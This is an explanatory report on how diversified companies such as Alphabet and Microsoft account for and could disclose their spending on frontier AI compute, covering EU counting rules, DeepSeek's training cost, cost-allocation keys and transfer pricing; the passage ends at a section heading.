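# Measuring and disclosing compute spending on frontier AI within diversified companies

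## What is spending on frontier AI compute, and who wants to know it?

Spending on frontier AI compute is what a company pays for the processing, or compute, that AI chips do to create and run frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT models. Creating one takes an enormous amount of compute, and running it for the public takes more. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations or accelerator-hours (one AI chip in use or reserved for one hour), while accountants measure it by the cost of providing it.

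Specialist developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI mainly develop and sell frontier models, so nearly all of their spending on computing relates to those models. Diversified companies have other large businesses as well. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, but also Google's search engine, YouTube, the Waymo robotaxi service and a cloud business that rents computing to other firms. SpaceX develops the Grok models, but also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. The accounts of such companies include large totals for data centres and research, but no separate figure for the cost of frontier models.

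### Developing and serving a model on the same chips

The final training run is the giant computation that produces a finished AI model, and people often picture it as the whole of AI development. It begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast amount of writing. Post-training follows, in which developers use other methods to improve the model's reasoning and shape its behaviour.

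Much of the work comes earlier, though. Developers run experiments at various sizes to find out which ideas work, generate synthetic data (text written by existing models to train new ones), and train models that they never release. Development compute covers all of this. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which only about $500 million, or a tenth, went to the final runs of released models.

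Once a model is finished, the company serves it, which means running it to answer users or power products. Serving, also called inference, continues for as long as people use the model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from a research group that tracks the industry's computing, puts OpenAI's 2025 split between R&D and inference at roughly even.

A chip's design does not determine which of these jobs it does. On Microsoft's (2025) October earnings call, chief executive Satya Nadella described a "fungible fleet" that handles pre-training, post-training, synthetic data and inference, as well as databases, streaming and recommendation engines unrelated to frontier models. Hardware has since become a little more specialised. In April 2026, Google announced separate training and serving versions of its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), but Vahdat notes in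 *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both versions can run various workloads. A count of Google's training chips would therefore be only indirect evidence of how much training it does.

Companies pool their chips because idle ones are expensive. When a training run finishes or search traffic drops overnight, they can use the capacity for something else. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said in a conference transcript published in March (Alphabet, 2026) that the company wants to use its installed chips as much as it can, around the clock if possible, and that moving capacity to where it is needed is "incredibly important".

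Pooling also lets managers ration chips when they are scarce, as they usually have been. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said on a company call in January 2026 that new chips go first to Microsoft's own applications, such as its Copilot assistants, then to research and development, with the remainder going to Azure, its cloud business. By contrast, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts in July 2026 that Google first sets aside the capacity it needs to stay at the front of AI development and then divides the rest among Search, YouTube and Cloud, according to Techzine's *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers*.

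The group with first priority for compute does not necessarily receive the largest share. Ashkenazi expected about half of Alphabet's machine-learning compute in 2026, or slightly more, to go to Cloud. She said that Alphabet adds up the demand from each business, estimates the cost and expected return, and then tracks the results frequently. The company therefore has at least a working breakdown of compute by user, even if nobody has prepared one to the standard an accountant would require.

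### One data centre's path through the accounts

When a company builds a data centre and fills it with chips, the cost first appears as capital expenditure, the money it spends in a period on long-lived assets. Alphabet's capital expenditure was $91 billion in 2025. About 60% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on chips, and about 40% on data centres and networking equipment.

Capital expenditure can be measured in more than one way. Microsoft reported capital expenditure of $34.9 billion for the quarter to September 2025 but paid only $19.4 billion in cash for property and equipment. Most of the difference came from finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases, and from goods Microsoft had received but not yet paid for.

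A company spreads capital expenditure over the years it expects to use the asset, rather than deducting it all from profit when it spends the money. Each year's share is called depreciation. Microsoft depreciates its servers over six years, while it expects its data centre sites to bring in money for fifteen years or more. The company also has running costs, which are electricity, network capacity, repairs, and the wages of data centre staff.

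The company then has to place these costs in its income statement, and where they go depends on how the chips are used. Cost of revenue covers delivering what the company sells, while research and development covers creating or improving products. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report for the period to June, lists infrastructure depreciation and energy among the main components of both. If a chip serves a cloud customer on Monday and runs an experiment for the next Gemini on Tuesday, its cost belongs partly under each heading. Research and development also includes the pay of engineers who work on everything else Alphabet makes, so that heading doesn't isolate spending on frontier models.

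An invented example shows how far apart the numbers can be. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre that opens on the first day of Year 1. It spends $6 billion of that on chips, which it depreciates over six years, and $4 billion on buildings and power equipment, which it depreciates over twenty. Energy and staff cost $0.3 billion a year. In Year 1 the company uses 30% of the accelerator-hours to develop models and the rest to serve customers. In Year 2 it prepares a new model, and development takes 60%.

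| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $10bn | $0 |
| Depreciation | $1.2bn | $1.2bn |
| Energy and staff | $0.3bn | $0.3bn |
| Yearly cost of the data centre | $1.5bn | $1.5bn |
| Share of accelerator-hours for development | 30% | 60% |
| Cost of development compute | $0.45bn | $0.9bn |

Treating capital expenditure as the cost of training would overstate that cost by a factor of 22 in Year 1. In Year 2 it would show no spending at all, although the real cost had doubled. The training cost also depends on how long the company expects its chips to last. If it expected four years of use instead of six, the Year 1 figure would rise from $0.45 billion to $0.6 billion for the same amount of computation.

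Alphabet's figures show the same pattern. In 2025 it had $91 billion of capital expenditure and about $21 billion of depreciation. In the first half of 2026 it bought $80.6 billion of property and equipment and recorded $13.6 billion of depreciation. When a company builds faster every year, its purchases far exceed the depreciation it records, which catches up later. Both figures include the machines used for Search, YouTube and Cloud, so neither is the cost of training.

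A company that trains a model on rented chips, by contrast, can add little or nothing to its capital expenditure, because companies normally record short rentals immediately as expenses. Pichai said, for example, that Google would temporarily lease capacity from other firms in the third quarter of 2026 because some of its own systems were late.

### How a group divides shared costs

Large companies report results by segment, or main part of the business. Alphabet has three segments: Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube; Google Cloud; and Other Bets, a collection of smaller ventures. Some costs, called unallocated costs, stay at the group level. Alphabet includes much of the cost of developing its general AI models there, mixed with other items.

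To divide the rest, a company needs an allocation key, a rule for splitting a common cost among users. Alphabet divides the cost of its technical infrastructure "generally based on usage, headcount, or revenue". In Year 1 of the example, the model developers would bear $450 million of the cost if the key were usage, but $75 million for the same work if the key were headcount and they made up 5% of the staff.

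A transfer price is what one part of a group charges another for goods or services. If one subsidiary owned the data centre and another developed the models, the owner could charge at cost or at the higher rate an outside customer would pay, and the developer's apparent spending would depend on which rate it used. These charges cancel out when the parent combines the group's accounts, so the total stays the same and outsiders generally do not see the price.

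### Who wants the figure

Regulators want to know how much companies spend on frontier AI compute so they can decide which companies a law should cover. Proposals for frontier AI rules have often applied to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover companies instead, and they suggest a company's total yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, as one possible trigger. Their reason is that training compute is no longer a good guide to what a model can do, partly because newer models improve when they use more compute to answer. Their main example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly fell below the threshold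 of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

A yearly total does settle some awkward questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for instance, whether a training run that fails and restarts should count twice towards a model's compute, and whether the compute used to generate synthetic data should count at all. Under a spending test, all of this compute can be counted, because the company paid for it in the course of developing AI.

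This simplifies the task for a specialist developer. For a diversified company, the difficulty becomes separating frontier AI from the rest of the business. At Alphabet, for example, the question is whether work on YouTube's recommendations or Waymo's driving software counts. The answer probably does not affect whether a law applies to Alphabet, because the company would exceed almost any threshold a legislature might choose. But it could well determine whether a law applies to a large group with a modest AI laboratory.

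Investors have a more immediate interest. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital expenditure reached $51.4 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and the company spent $9.1 billion more on investment than its operations brought in. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* reported that Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading, though profit and advertising growth had also disappointed. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* reported that Alphabet expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, and that Wall Street is growing hesitant about such sums.

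Investors lack a way to connect the spending to what it earns. A Morgan Stanley analyst asked Hood about this in January, after Microsoft's shares had fallen despite strong profits. She answered that investors were comparing all of the capital expenditure with Azure's revenue alone, although many of the chips had gone to other uses. She added that customers had already contracted for much of the new capacity, in many cases for most of the chips' useful life. That is reassuring about the chips Microsoft rents out, but no such contracts cover the chips its own researchers use, where the return depends on how good the resulting models are. Investors need to know how many chips are in each group to judge the risk well.

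Researchers who study AI progress want the figure because compute is one of the main inputs to that progress. They use it to compare developers, project growth, and estimate how cheaply a follower could catch up. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, as Denain and Wu note, a competitor who learns this from the leader could repeat the result for a fraction of the cost.

Chip ownership is a poor substitute for this information. Epoch AI estimates that the leading frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and puts Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 between about 1 million and 2.5 million. It attributes the width of this range to its uncertainty about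 how Google divides compute among its laboratory, its cloud customers and its other AI work. The range for OpenAI, which has disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet, is narrower, at 1.25 million to 2.2 million. These figures include compute used for serving models, so the range for development alone would presumably be wider relative to its size.

There are three questions to answer about any diversified company. First, how much does it spend in a year on compute for frontier models, and how much of that goes on development? Second, what share of the company's total activity does this spending represent? A billion dollars of compute can account for most of a small laboratory's activity but very little of Alphabet's, and some rules or investment decisions may depend more on the proportion than on the amount. Third, can anyone outside the company check the answers? Alphabet and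 Microsoft clearly track how they allocate their chips, but they have disclosed only fragments of that record, mostly in remarks to financial analysts.

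## Which activities count as developing a frontier model?

Everybody counts the final training run as part of developing a frontier model. Opinions differ about most other uses of compute, from failed runs to the developer's own staff asking a finished model for help. What to include depends largely on the purpose of the count.

Regulators have usually wanted a compute figure for a single model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer has extra duties if its model has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes this of any general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^25 operations. The count is a proxy for the model's capabilities, so it makes sense to exclude computation that did not improve them. But someone who wants to know what a company spends needs the total for the year, including money spent on ideas that failed.

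All the published counting rules count compute for a single model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published its *Issue Brief* in 2024. It is a page of principles and is still the version on the Forum's website. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the Act, published draft guidelines for comment in April 2025 in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025). The European Commission (2025) issued the final guidelines that July, with several changes, and its website still offered the same text in late August 2026. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

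| Activity | Frontier Model Forum, 2024 | AI Office draft, April 2025 | European Commission, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | Excluded if discarded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but excluded by the general rule |
| Experiments | Excluded if discarded | Excluded | Excluded if they only teach the staff something |
| Synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counted | Counted unless the data is public |
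| Training a teacher model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Counted | Counted, except for training reward models |
| Safety testing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned for finished models | Excluded if purely diagnostic |
| Staff use of models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Updates after release | Only the best variant reported in each period | A large update makes a new model | Part of the same model |

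### Failed runs and experiments

Large training runs break down fairly often, because chips fail or the learning process becomes unstable, so developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as they go. Suppose a run needs 100 days, goes wrong on day 60, and resumes from a checkpoint made on day 50. The company pays for 110 days of computing to get a model with 100 days of training. If it had to restart from scratch, it would pay for 160.

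The Frontier Model Forum excludes compute spent on discarded branches of a training run, because information from those branches does not explicitly enter the final model. The European Commission also excludes this compute. It asks developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but exempts compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans". This exemption covers failed runs that may teach engineers a great deal but contribute nothing directly to the finished model.

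That is reasonable for estimating what a model can do, but wrong for a yearly spending figure, because the company had to rent or run the chips for all 160 days. The same reasoning answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's question about whether to count a restarted run twice. The spending figure should include every hour once, whether or not the work done in it was kept.

The same reasoning covers experiments. The AI Office proposed excluding research, prototyping, small test runs and hyperparameter tuning (the search for good training settings) because they come before the main run. The final guidelines instead use the test about human lessons, which also works for experiments that continue during the main run.

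A practical reason to leave experiments out of a count for one model is that an experiment might influence five later models or none, and nobody could say what fraction of it belongs to each. A yearly total for the company avoids this problem and captures far more of the spending. If Denain and Wu are right that final runs made up only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, a rule that excludes experiments could miss most of the spending.

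### Synthetic data and teacher models

Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute, because a developer may produce many answers to each question and keep only the best.

When a developer generates training data, the European Commission counts the compute spent on rejected samples only if the developer keeps others from the same batch. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer could not have found those 10 without generating the rest. If the experiment fails and the developer discards every sample, none of the compute counts.

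The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from the rest of the public internet. The exemption is fair to someone who collects web pages without knowing that a machine wrote some of them. It is more generous to a company that generates a dataset and publishes it, because the wording covers both cases.

The draft had no such exemption. Developers who buy synthetic data, or generate it with another company's model, may not know how many samples the supplier rejected, so the AI Office proposed to accept reasonable estimates from them, with a note of the method. A spending count should record bought data as a purchase, because the supplier has already paid for the compute. Adding an estimate of the supplier's compute to the buyer's would count that compute twice across the industry.

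Teacher models are harder to classify. In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) to imitate the answers of a larger, more expensive one (the teacher). The student is much cheaper to run and can be nearly as good. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research-information institute, pointed out in its reply to the consultation that it was unclear how far distillation counted towards the limit.

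When a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, the final guidelines do not require it to count the compute used to train the teacher, but it must count the compute the teacher uses to generate the student's private training data. If the developer copies or merges the teacher's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), however, it must count the compute used to train the teacher.

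The Commission does not explain this distinction in its annex. One argument for it is that adding the teacher's cost to every student's inflates the total. If a company spends $400 million on a teacher and $50 million on each of three students, it has spent $550 million. If each student's count includes the teacher, the three counts add up to $1.35 billion.

The opposite argument is that the student could not have become so capable without the teacher, so a count that leaves out the teacher's compute is a poor guide to what the student can do. This argument seems right, though limited, and it makes distillation the weakest point in the EU's count. A company's yearly total again avoids having to choose whether to count the teacher's compute toward the student, because it includes that compute once, in the year the company trains the teacher, even if no customer ever uses the teacher.

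### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers rely heavily on this method to teach models to reason and write software. Most of the steps involve running the model, because it has to produce a huge number of attempts to learn from.

The AI Office listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which scores are based on people's preferences, among the activities to count. Under the final guidelines, any compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters counts. This presumably includes the compute used to generate the model's attempts during training, even bad ones, for the same reason that discarded synthetic data counts. The guidelines exclude the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that grades the attempts.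 They do not mention the compute used to run the reward model, but it would seem to fall under the general rule because the scores are used directly in training.

These details mattered less when lawmakers wrote the Act. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training then made up 90% to 99% of all training compute, and notes that developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training for reasoning. In April 2025 the AI Office still assumed that pre-training made up the vast majority of training compute. But *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, warned that newer methods rely on running models as much as on training them. It acknowledged that its advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

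A diversified company may count some of its development compute as serving, because a chip that generates attempts for reinforcement learning does the same kind of work as a chip that answers customers. This will happen if the company sorts its compute by type of workload, or treats everything on its serving chips as serving. It needs to sort by purpose, which means recording which project each job is for.

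### Testing, staff use and updates after release

The European Commission excludes compute used for "purely diagnostic" work, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because measuring a model does not make it more capable. It also means that a developer just below the threshold has no reason to skimp on tests to stay under it. Compute used for safety training does count, because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its parameters.

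Developers often use the same test both to assess a model and to guide its development. For example, a developer may run a coding test to check for dangerous abilities and then use the scores to choose between two versions of the model. Because such testing is hard to classify as purely diagnostic, a spending figure should include all of it as development compute, preferably with safety work on a separate line so that readers don't mistake a company's caution for extravagance.

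None of the three documents covers staff use of finished models. When an engineer asks a model to write part of its successor's code, the company's systems may record the compute as serving, as they would for a customer's request. Under the Commission's rule about human lessons, compute used by a model that only advises an engineer would probably not count. It is less clear whether compute counts when the model designs an experiment, runs it and changes the training recipe without human intervention, because no human has then learnt the lesson.

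The simplest way to classify compute spending is by what the employee using the compute is working on. Compute that staff use to build the next frontier model counts as development, while compute that the sales department uses to write emails does not. The company would need records of usage by team, and some usage would still be hard to classify, such as that of a programmer who maintains software for both the AI laboratory and the search engine.

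Learning after release raises the question of when an updated model counts as a new one. The draft would have treated an update as a new model if it used more than a third of the relevant threshold, or roughly 3 × 10^24 operations for the most capable models. The Commission dropped this rule and now treats all of the developer's work on a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model, whether before or after release. However, the Act's explanatory text describes cumulative compute as work done "prior to deployment", so it is unclear how much later training a developer should add to the total.

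The Frontier Model Forum was mainly concerned with limiting paperwork. A developer may make many variants of one model, so the Forum suggests reporting only the best of them in a given period, such as six months. However, the company still pays for the variants it doesn't report.

In a yearly account, the compute used to update a model counts as development in the year of the update. The compute used for ordinary conversations with customers counts as serving, even if the developer later trains on them, because the company would have had to answer those customers anyway. Only the extra compute used to prepare the conversations and train on them counts as development.

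### Do narrow counts invite gaming?

A rule that excludes some activities gives a company a reason to move work into them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, connects compute thresholds with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Under the EU's rules, a company has at least one obvious way to keep a model's official total below the threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose it trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 operations and never releases it. The teacher then uses 2 × 10^24 operations to write training data for a student model, and training the student takes another 7 × 10^24. The student's official total leaves out the teacher's training, so it is 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The whole project used 5.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly six times the threshold.

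Publishing the synthetic data would lower the student's official total further, to 7 × 10^24, but competitors could then use the data too. The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer honestly believes it is accurate to within 30%, so the true figure behind a reported 9.5 × 10^24 could be as high as about 1.2 × 10^25.

The student might still be covered, however, because the Commission can classify a model by its capabilities, whatever its compute. Staying under the threshold removes only the automatic presumption. The teacher might be covered too. The Act's definition excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before release, but its explanatory text says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so a company that kept a powerful teacher in-house would be taking a legal risk.

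Bad faith would also be hard to prove, because small models are cheaper to serve and companies would distil them even without a law. There is a good theoretical case that narrow counts encourage gaming, but it does not show that any company has trained a model differently to stay under a threshold. It is more certain that ordinary engineering makes the official number less informative, even when no one is trying to cheat.

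A broader count would prevent some of these ways of lowering the total but create others. Erben and colleagues recommend counting by default everything that directly changes the parameters of a released model, with specific exceptions. This covers more than pre-training but still leaves out experiments. If a law counted all of a company's development compute, moving work from the final run to a teacher model would not lower the total. A diversified company would instead be tempted to describe frontier research as work for one of its many other businesses, such as advertising or cloud services.

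The advantage of narrow counts is that they are easier to check. A developer can estimate the operations in a planned run before it begins, either from the model's design or by multiplying the number of chips, the hours, the chips' top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. There is no comparable formula for deciding whether an experiment belonged to Gemini or to YouTube.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

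The best-known case of a narrow cost count making headlines is DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. News reports worldwide repeated that it had cost less than $6 million, often alongside the billions American companies were spending.

In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took only 5,000.

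DeepSeek stated in the same report that this sum covered only the official training run, not earlier research or the experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Because the sum is a number of chip-hours multiplied by a price, it also leaves out researchers' wages and does not show what DeepSeek paid for its chips. DeepSeek also reported that post-training used reasoning examples from an internal version of R1, another of its models, but the cost table has no line for training that version.

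The figure is a reasonable estimate of what a final run costs. Pricing the hours at a market rate also makes companies comparable whether they own their chips or rent them. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have valued training in a similar way, using the average price of cloud computing when the run began. But the estimate depends on the price used, and at $3 an hour the same run would have cost $8.4 million.

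Comparing DeepSeek's figure with other companies' total budgets was a mistake. DeepSeek looks about 900 times cheaper than OpenAI if its figure is compared with the $5 billion that Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. It looks about 90 times cheaper if the comparison is with the roughly $500 million OpenAI spent on final runs, and even that amount covers a year's worth of models, while DeepSeek's figure covers one.

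DeepSeek-V3 also shows how a capable model can fall below a legal threshold. The AI Office's draft included a standard approximation of training compute, which multiplies the number of parameters a model uses at each step by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at each step and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

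DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. That figure covers only the last stage, because the released version of R1 began as the base version of V3. Under the Commission's rule on inherited weights, the compute that produced the base version would also count towards R1.

### The share depends on the denominator

The share of spending that goes to frontier development depends on what the spending is divided by, as well as on what is counted. Suppose a company spends $0.5 billion in a year on the final training run of a frontier model, $2.5 billion on other development compute, and $4 billion on serving its AI models. Its total costs across all its businesses are $100 billion.

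Suppose the $2.5 billion consists of $1.6 billion for experiments and failed runs, $0.4 billion for private synthetic data, $0.3 billion for training a teacher, $0.15 billion for testing, and $0.05 billion for staff use. The Commission's rules count operations for one model, but putting prices on those operations shows how much it matters which activities are included.

| What the count includes | Amount | Share of AI compute ($7bn) | Share of total costs ($100bn) |
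|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | $0.5bn | 7% | 0.5% |
| Final run and private synthetic data, roughly the Commission's count | $0.9bn | 13% | 0.9% |
| All development compute | $3bn | 43% | 3% |

For the same year, a spokesman could truthfully say that training the company's model accounts for 0.5% of its costs, while a critic could truthfully say that developing new models uses 43% of its AI compute.

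Each denominator suits a different question. Development compute as a share of total costs helps an investor judge how badly a failed model would hurt the group. It is a poor measure of how committed the company is to frontier AI, because it changes when unrelated businesses grow or shrink. If the company bought a supermarket chain with $50 billion of yearly costs, the share would fall from 3% to 2% even though spending on development compute had not changed.

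The share of AI compute is better for comparing a diversified company with a specialist developer because it excludes unrelated businesses such as supermarkets. But the share falls as customers use the company's AI more. If serving costs doubled to $8 billion, development would drop from 43% of AI compute to 27%, even though development spending stayed at $3 billion. The percentage is therefore of little use without the dollar amount.

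A third option is to divide by the company's research and development expense. Some laws and proposals, including Ball and Ramakrishnan's, also use research spending as a separate test. If the hypothetical company's research and development expense were $20 billion and included all of its development compute, the share would be 15%.

The numerator and denominator must also cover the same activities and the same period. A model released in March may have been trained mostly in the previous year, so its cumulative compute can span two years' accounts. A year's capital expenditure is an even poorer match for a final training run, because it mostly pays for computing in later years.

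The percentages also depend on classifying compute correctly. If the invented company spent $0.5 billion on generating attempts for reinforcement learning, and its systems recorded that compute as serving, reported development compute would fall from $3 billion to $2.5 billion, or from 43% to 36% of AI compute. The total would still be $7 billion, so an outsider who checked only the total would not notice the error.

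## How can cost allocation and deals within a group hide the spending?

To divide its computing costs, a company has to sort jobs into development and serving, price each hour of computing, decide who pays for idle chips, and choose which subsidiary's books the cost goes into. Managers usually have ordinary reasons for these choices, such as saving paperwork or following tax law, but they can make the same research appear to cost either nothing or $6 billion.

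### One pool of chips, six answers

In a hypothetical group, a shared pool of AI chips costs $10 billion a year, including depreciation, energy and staff. The group uses the chips to serve customers for 50% of their hours and to develop models for 30%, and they stand idle for the other 20%. The model developers make up 5% of the group's staff and sell nothing themselves.

The bills for such a pool do not distinguish between projects. The electricity company charges for the whole site, and the chip supplier's invoice lists machines. Only the scheduling software, which assigns jobs to chips, records what each hour of chip time was used for. A group with good scheduling records can divide the cost by usage, but one that lacks them, or thinks the detail isn't worth the trouble, needs a cruder allocation key.

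| How the group charges for the pool | Development pays | Serving pays |
|---|---|---|
| By usage, sharing idle time in proportion | $3.75bn | $6.25bn |
| By usage, charging idle time to serving | $3bn | $7bn |
| By usage, charging idle time to development | $5bn | $5bn |
| By headcount | $0.5bn | $9.5bn |
| By revenue | $0 | $10bn |
| At a market price of twice the cost of each hour | $6bn | $10bn |

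Allocating shared costs by headcount makes sense for payroll or office space, because most employees need about the same amount. It works badly for AI chips, since a few researchers can use more computing than thousands of salespeople. Allocating by revenue is convenient because every business already reports its revenue, and it puts the cost on the businesses best able to pay. But it charges nothing to a laboratory with no sales, however many chips the laboratory uses.

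The best-known guidance on these choices comes from tax law. The *Transfer Pricing Guidelines* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, set out how companies in the same group should charge each other. The OECD (2022) recommends an allocation key that measures usage and is easy to verify. For payroll services, it notes, the number of staff may be a better measure of usage than turnover. By the same reasoning, the natural key for a pool of AI chips is accelerator-hours.

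Alphabet uses all three kinds of key but does not specify in its segment note which costs each one divides. It does describe the computing part of its general AI model development as "technical infrastructure usage costs", which suggests that it meters the chips its model developers use. The results of $0.5 billion and zero show what a badly chosen key could do, but they therefore probably do not resemble Alphabet's treatment of Gemini.

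A group can also use several keys for one pool, such as accelerator-hours for the chips and headcount for the support staff. In June 2026 the OECD proposed new guidance on services within groups. According to PwC's *Beyond cost plus*, the draft would allow multiple keys if no cost is counted twice, and would require a group to apply them consistently across recipients and years. KPMG (2026) noted that this was a discussion draft that member countries had not yet agreed to. The consistency rule would help here, because the choice of key is most harmful when it changes without notice.

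### Who pays for idle chips?

An idle chip uses less electricity than a busy one but costs nearly as much, because it still depreciates. Alphabet's *Financial Statements Glossary* explains that the company starts depreciating equipment once it is ready for its intended use. A server therefore adds no depreciation while it is being assembled, but adds the full amount once it is finished, even if it sits idle.

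In the invented pool, idle time costs $2 billion. If the users share that cost in proportion to the hours they use, development accounts for 30 of every 80 busy hours and pays $3.75 billion in total, including its share of the idle time. If customer demand then drops and serving falls from 50% of the hours to 30%, development accounts for half of the busy hours and its bill rises to $5 billion, although the researchers have done the same work.

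Cost accountants often try to assign the cost of spare capacity to the activity that caused it. If the group bought extra chips to handle busy evenings, serving should pay for the chips left idle at night, and development's bill is $3 billion. If the group built the pool for a giant training run and the chips then sat idle until the next one, development should pay for the idle time, and its bill is $5 billion. The OECD applies similar logic to emergency computer back-up, which a company may need to have available even if it never uses it. It suggests dividing the standby cost in proportion to each company's spending on computer equipment.

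The clearest approach is to report the cost of unused capacity separately, for example with $3 billion for development, $5 billion for serving and $2 billion for unused capacity. Readers can then see that cost and decide how to treat it.

The result also depends on what counts as idle. A research team may reserve chips for a run that starts a week late. If half of the idle hours in the example were reservations for development, development's share of all hours would be 40%, and its bill would be $4 billion before any of the remaining idle time was allocated. A company that counts only the hours when chips are calculating would leave out the $1 billion for those reserved hours.

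### Charging at cost or at the market rate

If one subsidiary owns the chips and another employs the model developers, the group needs to set a transfer price for using them. Tax authorities generally require an arm's-length price, one that independent companies would agree on. Otherwise a group could overcharge a subsidiary in a high-tax country and collect the profit in a low-tax one.

The OECD usually favours the market price if a comparable sale exists, including a sale by the same subsidiary to an outside customer. Without a good comparison, groups often start from cost and add a profit margin. The OECD does not require a profit, because the market price of a service can be lower than the cost of providing it. In exceptional cases, tax authorities may also accept a charge at cost to save themselves and the group the work of finding a market price. They are unlikely to do so when the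 service is one of the supplier's main activities, as it probably would be for a subsidiary that exists to run data centres.

If the chip-owning subsidiary in the example charges a market price of twice its cost, development is billed $6 billion and serving $10 billion. The subsidiary collects $16 billion for a pool that costs $10 billion, so it makes a $6 billion profit even after paying for the idle time. The laboratory's costs double from $3 billion to $6 billion, although it uses no more chips.

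Market prices for AI computing can be well above cost when chips are scarce. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* compares the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing with a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which SpaceX gave in an earlier draft of the filing and later removed. It concludes that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month. That is hard to believe if the investment includes chips, and the article does not specify whether the construction cost covers them. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of SpaceX's profit margin, though the rent is a real market price.

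Both kinds of price are useful. Cost measures the resources the group used. The market price is closer to what a specialist developer would pay for the same computing, and to what the group gave up by not renting its chips to someone else.

### One model in several products

Usage records can show who used a chip, but not who benefited from the model. Suppose the $3 billion of development in the example produces one model for both a search engine and a cloud service. That spending is a joint cost, and there is no correct division to measure, because no particular part of the training belongs to either one.

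Accountants can at least rule out some ways of dividing a shared model's cost. Suppose a group spends $3 billion on a model for both search and its cloud service. A model good enough for search alone would have cost $2 billion, and one good enough for the cloud service alone would have cost $2.5 billion. Search should pay no more than $2 billion, the cost of its own model, and at least $0.5 billion, the amount the group would have saved by making a model only for the cloud service. Any share between those limits is defensible.

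The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is one way to split a shared cost. It considers every order in which the products could join the project and averages the cost that each one adds. Search adds $2 billion if it joins first and $0.5 billion if it joins second, so it pays the average, $1.25 billion. The cloud service adds $2.5 billion if it joins first and $1 billion if it joins second, so it pays $1.75 billion. The method treats both products evenly, but it relies on estimated costs for two separate models, one for each product, that nobody built.

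Splitting the cost in proportion to revenue doesn't require such estimates. But if search brought in 80% of the two products' revenue, its share would be $2.4 billion, more than a separate model for search would have cost.

Alphabet avoids much of this difficulty by keeping the cost of its general AI models at group level. The development cost therefore stays in one place, although Alphabet combines it with philanthropy, legal costs and other central expenses. Alphabet's segments also look more profitable because they do not bear that cost. If Alphabet charged the models to Search, YouTube and Cloud, each business's reported costs would be more realistic, but the total for model development would be harder to find.

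A group that wants only its total spending on frontier AI development does not need to divide the cost among products. It does need to divide the cost of a project that also has another purpose. If engineers prepare a collection of videos for training both a frontier model and a recommendation system, any percentage assigned to the frontier model is partly a convention. The company can choose a reasonable percentage, explain it and keep using it.

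### Research by one subsidiary for another

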